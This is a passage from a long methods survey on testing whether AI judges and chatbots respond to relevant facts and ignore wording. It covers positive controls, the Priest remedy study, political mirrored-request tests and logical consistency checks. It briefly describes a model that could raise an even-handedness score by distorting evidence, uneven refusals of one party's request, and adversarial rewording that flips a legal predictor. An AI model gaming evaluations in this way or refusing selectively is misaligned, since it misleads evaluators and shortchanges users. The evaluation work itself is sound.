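To expose such a system, the tester has to edit a relevant fact and check that the verdict changes. Such an edit is a *positive control*, a term laboratories also use for a sample known to contain a substance, which they run to check that the test can detect it. In the example of the mother's locked phone, the user could add that her mother is alive and has told her not to touch it. An assistant that helped with the original request should now refuse.

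| | Verdict unchanged | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact edited | Correct | Error: the system reacted to something that should not matter |
| Relevant fact edited | Error: the system missed something that should matter | Correct, if the verdict moved in the right direction |

Rewording tests cover only the top row. To test the bottom row, the tester has to know that her edit is big enough to change the right verdict, and which way the verdict should move, because a relevant fact isn't always decisive. For example, a customer who already has a bank's written admission of an overcharge deserves a refund with or without a second letter. A positive control therefore requires a little knowledge of the correct verdicts, which consistency tests otherwise don't need.

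### Scoring both rows

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores responses to irrelevant and relevant edits separately. S is the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same, and R is the share of relevant edits after which it changes. A system that denies everything scores S = 1 and R = 0, while one that reverses its verdict after every edit scores S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging S and R would hide this difference, because both systems would score 0.5.

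A system whose verdicts don't depend on the case changes them equally often after relevant and irrelevant edits, so its S and R add up to 1. The useful quantity is therefore S + R − 1, which is how much more often relevant edits change the verdict than irrelevant ones do.

Chen and colleagues had seven language models judge whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence, before and after edits. Relevant edits widened the claim, for example from one basin to all basins, or made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". Irrelevant edits changed the formatting, the register or the order of the clauses. Each model gave a score, and the researchers set the cut-off for a verdict so that every model changed its verdict after at most 10% of irrelevant edits. On average, the models changed their verdicts after 5.5% of irrelevant edits and only 31.9% of relevant ones, a difference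 of 26 points.

Llama 4 Scout tied for the highest stability, at 97.9%, but changed its verdict after only 9.3% of relevant edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the largest share of relevant edits, 56.1%, and ranked fifth for stability. That ranking partly reflects the cut-offs, because a different cut-off can raise stability while lowering sensitivity. This trade-off is another reason to report both stability and sensitivity.

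The experiment also showed how easily a tester can mistake an edit that should matter for one that shouldn't. The team asked a model to pad some sentences with harmless filler, but it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence never established. In the first batch of 46, most of the human annotators thought about two-thirds of the padded pairs differed in how much they claimed. Without the annotators, the researchers would have counted correct changes of verdict as errors.

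Testers can also edit the rule instead of the case. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave models a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, and asked whether the agent had behaved safely. A model that ignored the policy would pass any test that only reworded it, so they also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. This changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all of them from unsafe to safe, as it should. Rewrites that kept the policy's meaning changed at most 9.1% of verdicts beyond the noise floor. These figures suggest that the models do distinguish the two kinds of change, since changing the policy's meaning had several times the effect of rewording it and moved verdicts in a consistent direction. Weng and colleagues conclude instead that the models react to both with comparable strength and can't distinguish them.

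### The same complaint in 36 styles

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested both rows on the same set of complaints about financial companies, taken from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database. Three systems chose between no action, a non-monetary correction and a monetary remedy. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each returned a single choice, while Jev, a model from TypeSafe, returned a probability for each remedy.

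Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 social styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Priest first explored 2,000 complaints, then preregistered the main hypotheses and the analysis and ran that analysis once, on 1,000 new complaints with 72,000 rewrites. Preregistration prevents a researcher from trying many comparisons and reporting only the ones that came out well.

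Nine of the 12 predicted group differences held. Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles received slightly more generous remedies, while the kind of place made no detectable difference. These gaps were much more closely related to vocabulary, grammar and politeness than to the content of the complaint. The largest gap in the share of complaints that won money was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles in GPT-4o-mini's decisions.

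The gaps are small partly because the systems rarely awarded money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it for 8.6% of the rewrites, so a gap of 0.47 percentage points means complaints in the high-school style received money about 5% less often than those in the college style. When Priest pooled all 3,000 complaints, GPT-4o-mini's gap between high and low status was 0.84 points, or about 8% in relative terms.

After seeing the main results, Priest also calculated how often two style versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money. The decisions differed in 3.8% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% for GPT-5-mini. For Jev, the rate was 2.6% to 3.3% when its cut-off was set so that it awarded money as often as the GPT model it was compared with. GPT-4o-mini awarded money for 14.6% of complaints in some of the 36 styles but not in others, and GPT-5-mini did so for 22.9%.

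Some of this disagreement is noise. GPT-4o-mini chose the same remedy 97.2% of the time when given identical texts, so noise could explain up to about 2.8 of its 3.8 points of disagreement. Priest gives no comparable figure for GPT-5-mini, so it isn't clear how much of that model's 6.3% disagreement comes from the wording.

For the positive controls, GPT-4o-mini edited the facts of 200 complaints, with instructions to leave the wording and tone alone. A favourable edit added a documented bank error that cost the customer a stated sum. An unfavourable edit made the problem the customer's own mistake or the result of terms she had agreed to. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often after the favourable edit than after the unfavourable one, so its decisions clearly depended on the content of the complaints.

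Priest also scored the three remedies 0, 1 and 2 and compared the effect of these edits with the effect of style, measured by each system's largest group gap. The edits had 49 times the effect of style for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini. The ratio for GPT-5-mini is so high because its largest group gap was close to zero. The favourable edit moved its score by 0.89, less than the 1.17 for GPT-4o-mini. Group gaps are also averages, so opposite shifts cancel. For an individual customer, the better comparison for GPT-4o-mini is 91.5 points for the facts against 3.8 for style.

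These edits were blatant, however. The systems' instructions allowed money only for losses that the bank had caused, and the favourable edit stated such a loss outright. A system could pass this test and still miss subtler facts, as most of the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment did. Another edit multiplied every dollar amount by ten, and the two GPT models awarded money 6 to 12 points more often. It is debatable whether the amount should matter, since a larger loss doesn't make the bank any more at fault. A tester would have to decide whether to count this change as sensitivity or as error.

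### Checking the rewrites for altered facts

If the rewrites changed facts as well as style, some of the different remedies might be justified. To check for such changes, Priest had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare 40 complaints with all 36 rewrites of each, without seeing any decisions. Priest also included some of the positive-control edits to test the two models, which caught 98% to 99% of the edits that strengthened or weakened a complaint.

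Claude flagged a material change of fact in 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, but the two models agreed on which ones only slightly more often than chance. Priest then dropped every rewrite that either model had flagged or in which a dollar amount had changed. GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate on these complaints fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%, and Jev's from 3.3% to 3.0%.

The altered facts that the auditors found therefore explain little of GPT-4o-mini's disagreement, but the estimate for Jev is too imprecise to rule out a larger role. The auditors may have missed subtler alterations for both models. An auditor that notices an added bank error may still miss a change from "the bank overcharged me" to "I think the bank overcharged me". People find this hard too. The two human checkers in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of retold quarrels did not agree on which edits had made unintended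 changes.

### Group bias and individual arbitrariness

Suppose a system awards money to a share *a* of complaints only when they are in college style, and to a share *b* only when they are in high-school style. Then

group gap = a − b,

disagreement rate = a + b.

If *a* and *b* are both 4%, there is no group gap, yet 8% of complaints get a different remedy when the style changes. If *a* is 4% and *b* is zero, the disagreement rate is only 4%, but every disagreement favours the college style.

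If the average disagreement rate also holds for pairs that differ in education, GPT-4o-mini's gap of 0.47 points and disagreement rate of 3.8% imply that *a* is about 2.1% and *b* about 1.7%. Lowering *a* to match *b* would remove the bias but leave a disagreement rate of 3.3%.

The two problems are also unfair in different ways. Group bias means that customers who write in a certain style lose more often than others. Arbitrariness need not disadvantage any group, but it gives some customers a worse remedy for no good reason. Priest cites an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that arbitrariness matters morally in itself, especially when one system decides for many people.

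The two problems also had largely separate sources. Priest broke down the variation in Jev's probability of a monetary remedy across rewrites of the same complaint. Social style effects that appeared with both rewriting models accounted for an estimated 1.6% of the variation, while systematic differences between the two models accounted for 47%. A further 39% came mostly from the particular paraphrase, and nearly all the rest came from noise and the order of the options. Money was Jev's most probable remedy for 6.6% of GPT-4o-mini's rewrites and 7.9% of GPT-5-mini's rewrites of the same complaints. This 1.3-point difference is more than twice the largest group gap in the held-out test, and a tester who used only one rewriting model would have missed it.

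Priest then tried a remedy on 500 of the complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 36 versions of each in one plain, polite style before deciding. Its education gap shrank by 94% and its status gap by 87%, while it kept 99% of its response to the positive controls. A repeat on 100 complaints was too imprecise to confirm those reductions. For Jev, the same rewriting reversed the age and education gaps but left them almost as large as before.

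Neither system's individual verdicts became detectably steadier. Even when Priest used three standard styles and took a majority vote, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement about money fell only from 4.1% to 3.6%, which could be chance. This is probably because a standardised complaint is itself another paraphrase. Standardising removes the average effect of a social style, but the verdict still depends on the words the rewriting model happened to choose.

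### Small disagreement rates when grants are rare

A disagreement rate of 3.8% sounds low, but a system that rarely awards money has few opportunities to disagree with itself. Suppose a system ignored the complaints and granted money at random with frequency r. Its verdicts on two versions of a complaint would then differ as often as two runs on a single case with approval probability r:

disagreement under random grants = 2r(1 − r).

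This comes to 50% when r is 50% but only about 2% when r is 1%, so a system that picked one complaint in a hundred at random would look very stable. The system that denies everything is the extreme case, with r and the disagreement rate both at zero.

| System | Share granted money (r) | Observed disagreement | Disagreement under random grants | Winners who would lose in another style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
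| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 15.7% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 20.2% | 28% |
| Jev, matched to GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.3% | 15.7% | 19% |
| Jev, matched to GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 2.6% | 20.2% | 11% |

GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate is about a quarter of what a lottery would produce, and GPT-5-mini's is almost a third. The last column shows the chance that a customer who won money would have lost if she had written in another style. For GPT-4o-mini, that chance is about one in five, which is much more worrying than the 3.8% disagreement rate. The model decides two versions of a complaint differently 3.8% of the time, and in half of those cases, or 1.9% of the total, the first version wins and the second loses. The first version wins 8.6% of the time overall, and 1.9 divided by 8.6 is 22%.

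A system can be more consistent than a lottery and still ignore the facts that should matter. If pᵢ is the chance that complaint i wins money across its different wordings, the observed disagreement equals 2r(1 − r) minus twice the variance of pᵢ. The reduction therefore measures how sharply the system distinguishes between complaints, on whatever basis. A system that paid every customer whose surname began with A, and no others, would make the same decision however a complaint was worded, and only a positive control would show that it ignored what the bank had done.

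### Features that change people's verdicts

Priest could take the positive controls from the systems' instructions, which tied money to losses caused by a bank's errors. Moral dilemmas come with no such instructions, so in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Adrian Sauter and Mona Schirmer chose features that psychologists have found to change people's verdicts.

The study started with 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The first edit spelled out the benefits, adding that the killing could prevent further deaths and crimes. The second described the hostages' terrified screams. The third replaced the hostages with "your family". Not every edit suited every dilemma, so there were 269 versions with added benefits, 138 with added emotion and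 178 with a closer relationship.

Twenty-two models, the newest from late 2025, each answered every version 60 times, across three question formats and both orders of the options, which averages out much of the effect of format. The researchers measured how much each edit changed the probability of choosing the action that breaks the rule. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, most by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. Step-by-step reasoning, tested with GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B, made little difference in most comparisons.

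This study includes no edits that should leave the verdict unchanged, which are the only kind a rewording test uses. The edits about benefits and emotion added 10 to 12 words on average, and any added sentence might change a model's verdict. But random sensitivity to wording would shift some verdicts in each direction, and these shifts were overwhelmingly towards breaking the rule. The content of the edits therefore probably mattered, though part of the effect may have come from drawing attention to the victims.

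The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People's answers shifted by 12.2 points when the victims were close to them, 10.5 when the description was emotional and 8.3 when it spelled out the benefits. Most models' answers shifted most when the description spelled out the benefits. The order among people is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap, running from 5 to 19 points for closeness to the victims and from 4 to 13 for benefits.

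The researchers tested whether models and people shifted most on the same dilemmas. They ranked the 20 dilemmas by the size of each shift and correlated the rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. GPT-5.1 scored between 0.03 and 0.11 on the three edits, and GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.28 and 0.50. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, had the highest score, 0.61 on the emotional edit, but it matched people's preferences on only 35% of the unedited dilemmas.

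These correlations are weak evidence that models and people respond to different dilemmas. Each participant saw one of four versions of a dilemma, so only about 33 people judged each version. The human shift on a single dilemma has a standard error of about 12 points, which is as large as the average shift. Much of the human ranking must be due to chance, so even a model whose judgments shifted exactly as people's do would correlate with it only moderately.

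### Whether people are the right standard

A larger survey would solve the statistical problems, but a developer would still have to decide whether a model's judgments should change in the same way as people's. The participants were instructed to follow their first intuition, so the survey recorded gut reactions rather than considered judgments. The participants were also mostly young and European.

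One reason to copy people is that their reactions may reflect considerations that nobody has written down. Most people think that a parent may do things for her own child that she may not do for a stranger, and a model that dismissed the relationship would give her poor advice. But people also respond to things that no one would defend. According to *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), experiments have shown that the roll of rigged dice can affect the length of a criminal sentence. In the paper's own tests, prestige swayed language models less than it sways people, but the models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, a tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them. Making these models imitate people across the board would weaken the victim effect but increase the influence of prestige.

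People also differ in which facts affect their decisions, even in the same experiment. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had reacted the same way in an earlier run of the experiment, while professional judges had been affected by sympathy but not by precedent. Changing the prompt did not make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. A developer who wanted a model to match human sensitivity to these facts would have to choose between matching the students and matching the judges.

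A newspaper column quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the judges' behaviour shows either fallibility or superior wisdom. The experiment can't settle which, because it shows what influenced the judges but not whether it should have. Sympathy may be relevant if the law gives judges discretion to show mercy, but it is not if their only task is to decide whether the lower court applied the law correctly.

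The decision-maker's role also matters in the hostage dilemma. A family tie can be a good reason for a relative to take a risk, but a judge with the same tie should not be hearing the case. The same edit can therefore belong in the bottom row of the table for a personal adviser and in the top row for a court. Surveys of people are a good way to find features a tester might have overlooked, but she still has to justify each one for the role the system will fill. She should record which row each edit belongs in, and which way it should move the verdict, before she sees how the model responds.

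## Comparing different cases that share the relevant features

Unlike rewordings of a single case, analogous cases can involve different people, subjects or sides of a dispute. The requests about the mother's phone and the father's phone are a close pair. In a more distant pair, a tenant wants help with a complaint about her landlord, and a landlord wants help with a complaint about his tenant.

Distant pairs, such as a landlord's case and a tenant's, can expose favouritism that rewording a single case would miss, because a system that always sides with tenants will do so however the case is worded. But these pairs are easier to dispute, because landlords and tenants have different legal duties. A system might have good reason to answer them differently, and the tester has to rule that out for every pair.

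Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave a general form for such tests. Let P be a relation between cases that people can check, and let Q be the relation that the right verdicts must then have to each other. A system f is consistent with the rule if, for all cases,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

A consistency test checks whether two cases that stand in some relation P receive verdicts that stand in a matching relation Q. If P holds and Q fails, at least one verdict is wrong. In a rewording test, P is "these mean the same" and Q is "these verdicts match". Q can also be an inequality. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Three designs other than rewording use different relations.

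| Design | Relation between the cases | Expected relation between verdicts | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored requests | The same task for opposing sides | Equally good help | One side gets a refusal or a weaker answer |
| Ordered pair | One case is stronger for a verdict in some relevant respect and weaker in none | The stronger case fares at least as well | The weaker case fares better |
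| Contradiction check | Questions whose answers bear on one another | All the answers could be true together | The answers cannot all be true |

### The same task for opposing sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a public test made up of 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests. The pairs cover 150 political topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, funny stories and questions about the research behind a position. In one pair, both requests are about healthcare policy, one from a Democratic perspective and the other from a Republican one.

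A Claude model reads both answers and judges whether they are even-handed, meaning that both are helpful and they match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. Because both answers have to be helpful, a model can't score well by refusing both sides. The grader also records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views, but Anthropic reports these separately.

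In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. These scores are not perfectly comparable, because the Claude, Grok and Llama models ran with their system prompts, while Gemini and GPT-5 ran without. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. If the score is the share of pairs that pass, failures fell from about 69 pairs to 23.

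Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports the newest even-handedness score, 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a site run by AI models, found no statement of how many pairs that test used or which model graded it. Anthropic warns that routine updates to the test change the scores, so results from 2025 and 2026 are not strictly comparable.

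When scores are this high, the grader's mistakes matter about as much as the model's. A grader that misjudges even 2% of pairs cannot distinguish a model that scores 98% from a perfect one. In the 2025 test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs they both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Some of this agreement is expected by chance, since two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had requested.

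Mirrored requests also need repeated runs. The Stochastic Parrot ran 36 mirrored pairs of its own and repeated some of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined to write the Republican version of an email to a neighbour in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. If the model treated both versions alike, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 50. A single run of each version could easily have produced two refusals or two emails, and the tester would have missed the gap. The 36 pairs are too few to check Anthropic's 99% figure, because a model that passed all of them might still fail one pair in ten over a longer test.

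Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) varied the person asking instead of the side. In the study, 167 people in five US states put the same election questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts, twice with its memory of them switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the partisan slant of each answer from −3 to +3 without being told which answers drew on memory. Switching memory on changed the slant by 0.16 standard deviations more than repetition alone did. The lean toward the user's own party was 0.08 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.07, so it could be chance. However, the team's pre-election audit of 160 users had also found answers that leaned the user's way. The design is a good model for mirrored requests because each user's repeated answers show how much the slant varies when nothing else has changed.

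Mirrored requests reveal little about what a model says when nobody tells it which side to take. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test that put political questions directly to six models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. A model could write equally good essays for either party on request and still favour one of them when asked a question directly. To measure that kind of bias, a tester has to score each answer on its own, as in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which uses about 500 prompts and five kinds of bias. This requires her to define an unbiased answer, which she doesn't have to do when comparing two answers.

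### When one side has better evidence

Mirrored requests are analogous only if the two sides deserve equally good answers, which sometimes they don't. Suppose two parties disagree about whether a minimum-wage rise cost jobs, and eight of the ten studies found that it did not. An honest model asked for research supporting each view will have more to cite for the view that it did not. A grader who compares the strength of evidence in the two answers may then mark the model down, and the model could raise its score by exaggerating the other two studies or leaving out some of the eight.

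Anthropic wants Claude to be factually accurate on every topic and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. This policy is sensible, but the score averages all pairs equally, so it doesn't show whether a model treated the two cases in a pair differently because the facts differed.

Differences in the evidence for each side matter more in some tasks than in others. A funny story doesn't depend on research, so it is hard to excuse a good joke for one party and a weak one for the other. Evidence matters more in a persuasive essay, though a writer with little of it can still argue from values. It matters most when the user asks what the research shows. Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5 mainly in humorous political stories and requests to convince the user of a position, so at least some of the older model's uneven answers were not due to the state of the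 evidence.

Testers should report the score for each type of task. They could also add positive controls, which are pairs of requests that should produce very different answers, such as one for the evidence that astronauts landed on the Moon and one for the evidence that they did not. A model that scored as even-handed on such a pair would be giving false balance.

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes a different standard, "maximum equal approval". Under this standard, as many people as possible on each side of a controversial topic should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who agree should be the same on each side. Stray thinks accuracy is not enough, because an answer can mislead people even if every fact in it is true.

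This standard replaces the grader's opinion with the opinions of the people in the dispute. It also partly answers the objection about evidence, since people can agree that an answer describes their view fairly even if it includes a remark that most studies contradict them. But some won't agree, and if the side with weaker evidence withholds approval until that remark is removed, a developer has to choose between equal approval and accuracy.

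### Making a case strictly stronger

To make an ordered pair, the tester takes one case and changes a relevant fact so that the case becomes stronger for some verdict without becoming weaker in any other respect. The probability of that verdict should then stay the same or rise. This way, she doesn't have to find two cases that deserve identical treatment. Researchers in the formal study of precedent call the corresponding inconsistency between two past decisions an *a fortiori conflict*. Here, the tester creates the second case herself and submits both to a live system.

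A tester needs to know less for this test than for a positive control. For example, she can use the fact that an extra conviction counts against releasing a defendant on bail without knowing whether it is enough to change the decision. But a system that denies everyone bail always passes, as it does in a rewording test.

Fluri and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5-turbo and the records of 1,560 criminal suspects that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to study bias in a risk-scoring tool. For each suspect, they created five variants with a worse record and five with a better one by changing the charge or the number of earlier offences. The model's answers amounted to yes, no or undecided. They counted a violation when the model gave a suspect a more favourable answer with a worse record than with a lighter one.

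At temperature 0, the researchers found violations for 78 suspects, or 5%. Most were mild, with the model moving to or from "undecided" in 68 cases. For the other 10 suspects, a clear yes became a no or the reverse. The main text describes all 78 as denials that changed when the record got worse, but according to the appendix, only three went from a clear no to a clear yes. Each suspect had ten chances to produce a violation, so the rate per comparison could be as low as 0.5%. At temperature 0.5, only 21 suspects had violations. Such a large change from a single setting suggests that the 5% is not a stable property of the model.

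Even so, three defendants would have been better off with another crime on their record, which is unacceptable in a court. Fluri and colleagues think the rate was low because each case had only a few facts, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule. Real bail files are longer and messier, so a test on those might find more such cases.

The order also depends on the question. Earlier researchers had used the same records to ask whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked instead whether the person should be released, because a longer criminal record might, past some point, go with a lower chance of reoffending, but it can't be a reason to grant bail. A tester who kept the old question might have counted a correct prediction as a violation.

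### Searching for the sentence that changes the verdict

Random pairs can miss rare failures, so Fluri and colleagues also searched for weak points. They trained a small language model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and it was right in about 82% of test cases. Each case is a list of facts. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase one fact and checked by hand that the meaning had not changed.

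Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact rarely flipped the prediction, and only where the model had already been close to 50%. The researchers then looked inside the model for the fact it gave the most weight. Paraphrasing that fact flipped 50% of the predictions of "no violation" and 7% of the predictions of "violation".

The 50% applies to a minority of cases. The model's published error rates suggest that it predicted a violation about three-quarters of the time, so the overall flip rate would be roughly 18%. That is still a lot for a change of wording, but the search was designed to find the worst sentence to paraphrase, so the result isn't comparable with flip rates from ordinary rewording. It is closer to what a lawyer might achieve if she could see the model's weights and kept rewriting the key fact until the prediction changed.

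Searching for failures also helped in chess, where rotating a board with no pawns and no castling should not change its evaluation. In the engine Leela Chess Zero, a search algorithm found up to nine times as many large differences in evaluation as random sampling did.

### Answers that cannot all be true

A contradiction check covers questions that may have different right answers. Suppose a model gives three answers: every lie is wrong, telling a dying woman her husband is at the shop would be a lie, and telling her so would not be wrong. Any two of these answers are compatible, but the three cannot all be true, so a tester who compares answers only in pairs will miss the contradiction.

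Fluri and colleagues checked forecasts in this way. The probability that women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 and the probability that they won't must add up to 1. GPT-4's two answers missed this by more than 0.2 for 10.9% of such pairs, and GPT-3.5-turbo's for 52.6%. The researchers also used Bayes' rule, under which

P(A | B) P(B) = P(B | A) P(A).

GPT-4 had "strong" violations of Bayes' rule in 58.8% of tests, hardly better than GPT-3.5-turbo's 68.6%. The paper suggests that more complicated checks may keep finding failures even as models improve greatly. However, the high rate comes partly from a stricter test. The paper measured violations of Bayes' rule by the square root of the difference between the two sides but kept the cut-off at 0.2, so a difference of only 0.04 counted as strong.

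Random variation explained little of the inconsistency. When the researchers repeated a forecasting question word for word, 6% of tests had a strong violation, compared with about 30% when they paraphrased it. Instructing GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering cut its negation failures from 10.9% to 2.9%, but there was no sign that fixing one kind of inconsistency fixed another. Its paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, a difference of five questions out of 104 that may be due to chance.

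### Moral theories in logical notation

Later researchers have applied similar checks to ethics and philosophy. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether a model can stick to one moral theory. They wrote four scenarios, including one in which a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband and her child says he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, they wrote three questions reflecting each of three theories: deontology, which is based on rules and duties; utilitarianism, which is based on the outcomes of acts; and virtue ethics, which is based on the character of the person acting.

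Three models each answered all 36 questions once, giving 108 answers. AI agents and human annotators then translated the answers into modal logic, a notation with symbols for what is necessary, possible or obligatory. The researchers checked every pair of answers within each set of three for contradictions.

The abstract reports contradiction rates "reaching up to 78%", which is seven of the nine pairs for the dementia scenario under deontology. Over the whole study, the researchers found contradictions in 19 of 108 pairs (18%): nine of 36 for deontology, seven for utilitarianism and three for virtue ethics.

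Some of those contradictions are doubtful because the questions differ in ways that matter. In the dementia scenario, one deontological question asks whether it is right to lie to the mother, and the other two ask whether it is right to tell her the truth. Someone who firmly approves of the lie should answer yes to the first and no to the others.

Another scenario concerns a library budget. In one utilitarian question, funding small rural branches would do far more good than adding convenience in the city. In another, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. For a utilitarian, outcomes are the relevant features, so these are different cases. Llama 3.1 8B's answer to the first question approved of funding the small branches, and its answer to the second allowed that favouring busy branches might be justifiable. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but a careful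 utilitarian might have said much the same. The translation made the conflict look sharper by changing "morally correct" to "obligatory".

Translation can also create a contradiction where there is none. In one answer about the dementia scenario, Llama wrote that the rightness of the choice depends on motives and consequences. In another, it wrote that rightness depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. The translators wrote "depends on" as "if and only if":

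M ↔ B and M ↔ O(W ∧ E).

Here M means that the choice is right, B means that it rests on motives and consequences, and O(W ∧ E) means that there is an obligation to do the weighing and consider the effects. It follows that B ↔ O(W ∧ E), which Nokhiz and colleagues treat as an inconsistency because it equates a description with an obligation. But both formulas are true when M, B and O(W ∧ E) are all true, so they don't contradict each other. In ordinary English, the two answers are nearly the same advice.

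The study also has no estimate of how much answers vary by chance, because each model answered each question only once. The models were small, at 7, 8 and about 20 billion parameters, so the results would be weak evidence about current leading models even if every contradiction were genuine.

The method could still work with better questions. Each question in a set should ask about the same act and add no new facts, and the models should answer it several times. The translators could also translate some pairs of answers that people have already judged compatible, to show how often the notation produces false alarms. A program could then check whether all the formulas in a set can be true together, which would catch contradictions that appear only when three answers are combined, as well as those between two.

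### Whether more consistent models reason better

Nobody can grade a model's answer on whether insects are conscious, because philosophers have not settled the question. Caspar Oesterheld has proposed that developers might reward models for consistency on such topics, in the hope that they would learn to think about them more carefully. People who disagree about the answers can often agree on how the answers should relate. For example, evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates about the likely outcome, implies taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. A model should therefore be at least as confident in taking one box as it is in the theory.

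Oesterheld's small preliminary experiment used simpler pairs. Models rated critiques of arguments on conceptual topics, along with 398 slightly reworded versions of those critiques that should have received the same ratings. Each model rated each version 20 to 40 times. If x̄ and ȳ are the average ratings of the two versions over n runs each, and s² is the variance between runs, then

(x̄ − ȳ)² − (s²ₓ + s²ᵧ)/n

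estimates the squared difference between the model's true average ratings. The second term subtracts the noise, so with yes-or-no verdicts this estimates the same (p − q)² as in the rewording tests.

Oesterheld then divided by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset, because otherwise a model that gave every critique nearly the same rating would look very consistent. Oesterheld points out that a model can get around this correction by giving many extreme ratings, which increases its variance but may not make it any harder to rate two versions alike.

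Across 32 models, those whose ratings better matched the dataset's own judgments were also somewhat more consistent, with a correlation of 0.38. That correlation excludes one extremely inconsistent model. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19, which could be due to chance, but hardly changes the rank correlation. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent.

For a developer, it matters more whether making a given model more consistent also makes it better. Oesterheld ran GPT-5 Nano with 116 random combinations of prompt and temperature and found a correlation of 0.24 between consistency and competence. Noisy measurements tend to hide a relationship, so the true correlation may be higher. Even at 0.24, if the relationship is roughly linear, the most consistent combination should be about 0.6 standard deviations better than average at the task. But the same experiment with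 Claude Haiku 3, using 105 combinations, gave a correlation of only 0.03, and Oesterheld could not collect more data because Anthropic had retired the model.

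## Agreement among raters and what it reveals about the rules

The simplest way to compare raters is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. Some of that agreement happens by chance. Two raters who each approve 95% of requests at random will still agree about 90% of the time.

The best-known agreement coefficient is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

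κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own approval rate but ignored the cases. If they approve shares p₁ and p₂ of the requests, then

Pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Two raters could agree on 90 of 100 requests in very different ways.

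| | Verdicts split evenly | Nearly all approved |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 45 | 90 |
| Both refuse | 45 | 0 |
| Only the first approves | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second approves | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
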